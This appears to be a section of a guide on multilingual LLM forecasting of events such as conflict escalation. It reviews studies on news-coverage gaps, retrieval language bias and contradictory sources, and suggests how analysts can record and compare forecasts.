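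### Does the model have the right evidence?

English news covers some countries far more thoroughly than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries, most of them in conflict, from 2020 to early 2026. The ratio ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel.

Nemkova then asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether conflict deaths in each country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level during a 30-day period. In the first version, the models received only the country's name and the dates. In the second, they also received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. The table compares their F1 scores with those of two simple methods, a rule that always predicts escalation and a logistic regression that uses 11 measures of recent violence but not the country's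 identity.

| | Least covered (53 of 210 cases escalated) | Middle (74 of 330) | Most covered (5 of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

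Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting events. If Llama also predicted escalation in all those 210 cases in French, its forecasts would be identical across languages but still wouldn't distinguish calm months from violent ones.

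The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. They were given only a country's name, and "no" is a sensible answer when 96 percent of cases don't escalate, but F1 gives no credit for a correct "no". The regression also had recent death counts, which the models didn't. Both models are old, and the least-covered countries differ from the others in many ways besides news coverage. The study suggests where local-language articles might help, but it didn't test whether they do, since it neither added such articles nor varied the prompt language.

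More evidence can make forecasts worse, as the event counts did for most of the countries. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models up to ten news excerpts per question. The models' average accuracy rose from 47 to 59 percent on finance but fell from 63 to 49 percent on entertainment. With only 25 questions per topic, part of this could be chance.

In one example, a model was asked whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. It correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but after reading news excerpts, it decided that MATS was the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer. A search in another language could bring up a different meaning of an abbreviation, so analysts should spell out names before searching.

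### Searching in local languages

Writing a question in the local language doesn't guarantee local sources. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, asked search engines and four models about 1,901 recent events in nine countries. For questions asked from within the country in its language, 41.3 percent of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, and the study didn't measure whether domestic sources led to better answers.

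The search software may be part of the problem. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that multilingual search tools strongly favour English documents. *All Languages Matter* (2026) finds that ranking tools often fail to put the most useful evidence first.

Once a model has the documents, the language of the question can affect which ones it relies on. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and changed only the language of the question. When just one article contained the answer, the commercial models usually found it whichever language the question was in.

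When the articles contradicted each other, all eight models tended to follow the one written in the language of the question. In one version, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer 76.5 percent of the time when asked in English and 20.4 percent when asked in the other language. A forecast that depends on disputed casualty figures could therefore change with the prompt language even if the evidence stays the same.

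In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found a much smaller effect when they hid two contradictory sentences among news articles in two languages. Language decided which sentence the model used in less than 10 percent of cases. The models again tended to favour the language of the prompt, and they tended to ignore information in Russian. The two experiments differ in many ways, including whether the model read two articles or dozens, so the size of the effect in a real forecasting system is uncertain.

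The models also rarely mentioned the contradiction. When given about 25,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 gave both answers in only 13 of 2,400 attempts. The prompt asked for just a name, which discouraged longer answers, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions after Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction. They cite other work in which leading models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions when told to look for them. Analysts should therefore ask the model to list conflicts between the sources before asking it for a forecast.

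Putting the question and the documents in the same language may also help. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that models answered non-English questions less accurately from English passages than from passages in the question's language. Kerche and colleagues cite a test with news in five languages, where translating the documents into English raised accuracy from 57.6 to 61.6 percent. An analyst could search in several languages, translate the documents into the language of the question, and keep the originals to check important details.

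Local sources need as much scrutiny as English ones. Where the state controls the press, local articles may all repeat the same official account, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

### Separating the evidence from the reasoning

If a model searches the web, changing the prompt's language can change which sources it finds as well as how it reasons. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of product recommendations, could not rule out that the question's language affected the recommendations only by changing what the search found, because the system it tested didn't show its sources.

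Analysts can separate the two by saving the articles and using the same set with both reasoning languages. In this invented example, the question stays in English throughout:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English articles only | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| English and Japanese articles | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Of the gap between the top-left and bottom-right forecasts, 0.02 comes from the reasoning language and 0.08 from the additional articles. An analyst who compared only those two forecasts might attribute the whole gap to Japanese reasoning. If the Japanese articles are reliable, the analyst should keep the higher forecasts, because the articles add relevant information. The 0.02 is an inconsistency, because it appears even when the model has the same evidence.

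### What to record

Someone else should be able to repeat the forecast and see where the languages came in. A record for the Bank of Japan question might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and date of each run |
| Question | English original, Japanese translation and the name of the person who checked it |
| Reasoning language | Japanese requested, Japanese in five of five runs |
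| Evidence | 12 English and 9 Japanese articles, saved with the search terms |
| Forecasts | 0.38, 0.44, 0.41, 0.36, 0.41 |
| Method of combining them | Mean, chosen before the first run |
| Decision rule | Fix the rate at 0.35 or above, set by the city's finance committee |
| Outcome | To add in July 2027 |

If the developer hides the model's reasoning, analysts should record the reasoning language as unknown. They should also keep the separate forecasts, because an average of 0.40 could come from five similar answers or from answers scattered between 0.10 and 0.70.

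The prompt should ask for "the probability that the event happens" rather than the model's "confidence". Karkar and Chopra asked for an answer and a confidence score, and their results suggest that models interpreted the score differently. GPT-4.1 was right on 88 percent of geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had always given a probability of at least 50 percent when it answered "yes" and at most 50 percent when it answered "no", its worst possible score would have been 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. GPT-4.1 probably sometimes gave its confidence in the answer "no", which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes". Translating a prompt could introduce this confusion in only one of the languages.

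An organisation that normally works in English could also run a random sample of its questions in a second language and keep both sets of forecasts until the events resolve. After a few hundred questions, it could check which language produced more accurate forecasts, whether averaging the two forecasts improved accuracy, and whether large gaps between them were a sign of poor forecasts.
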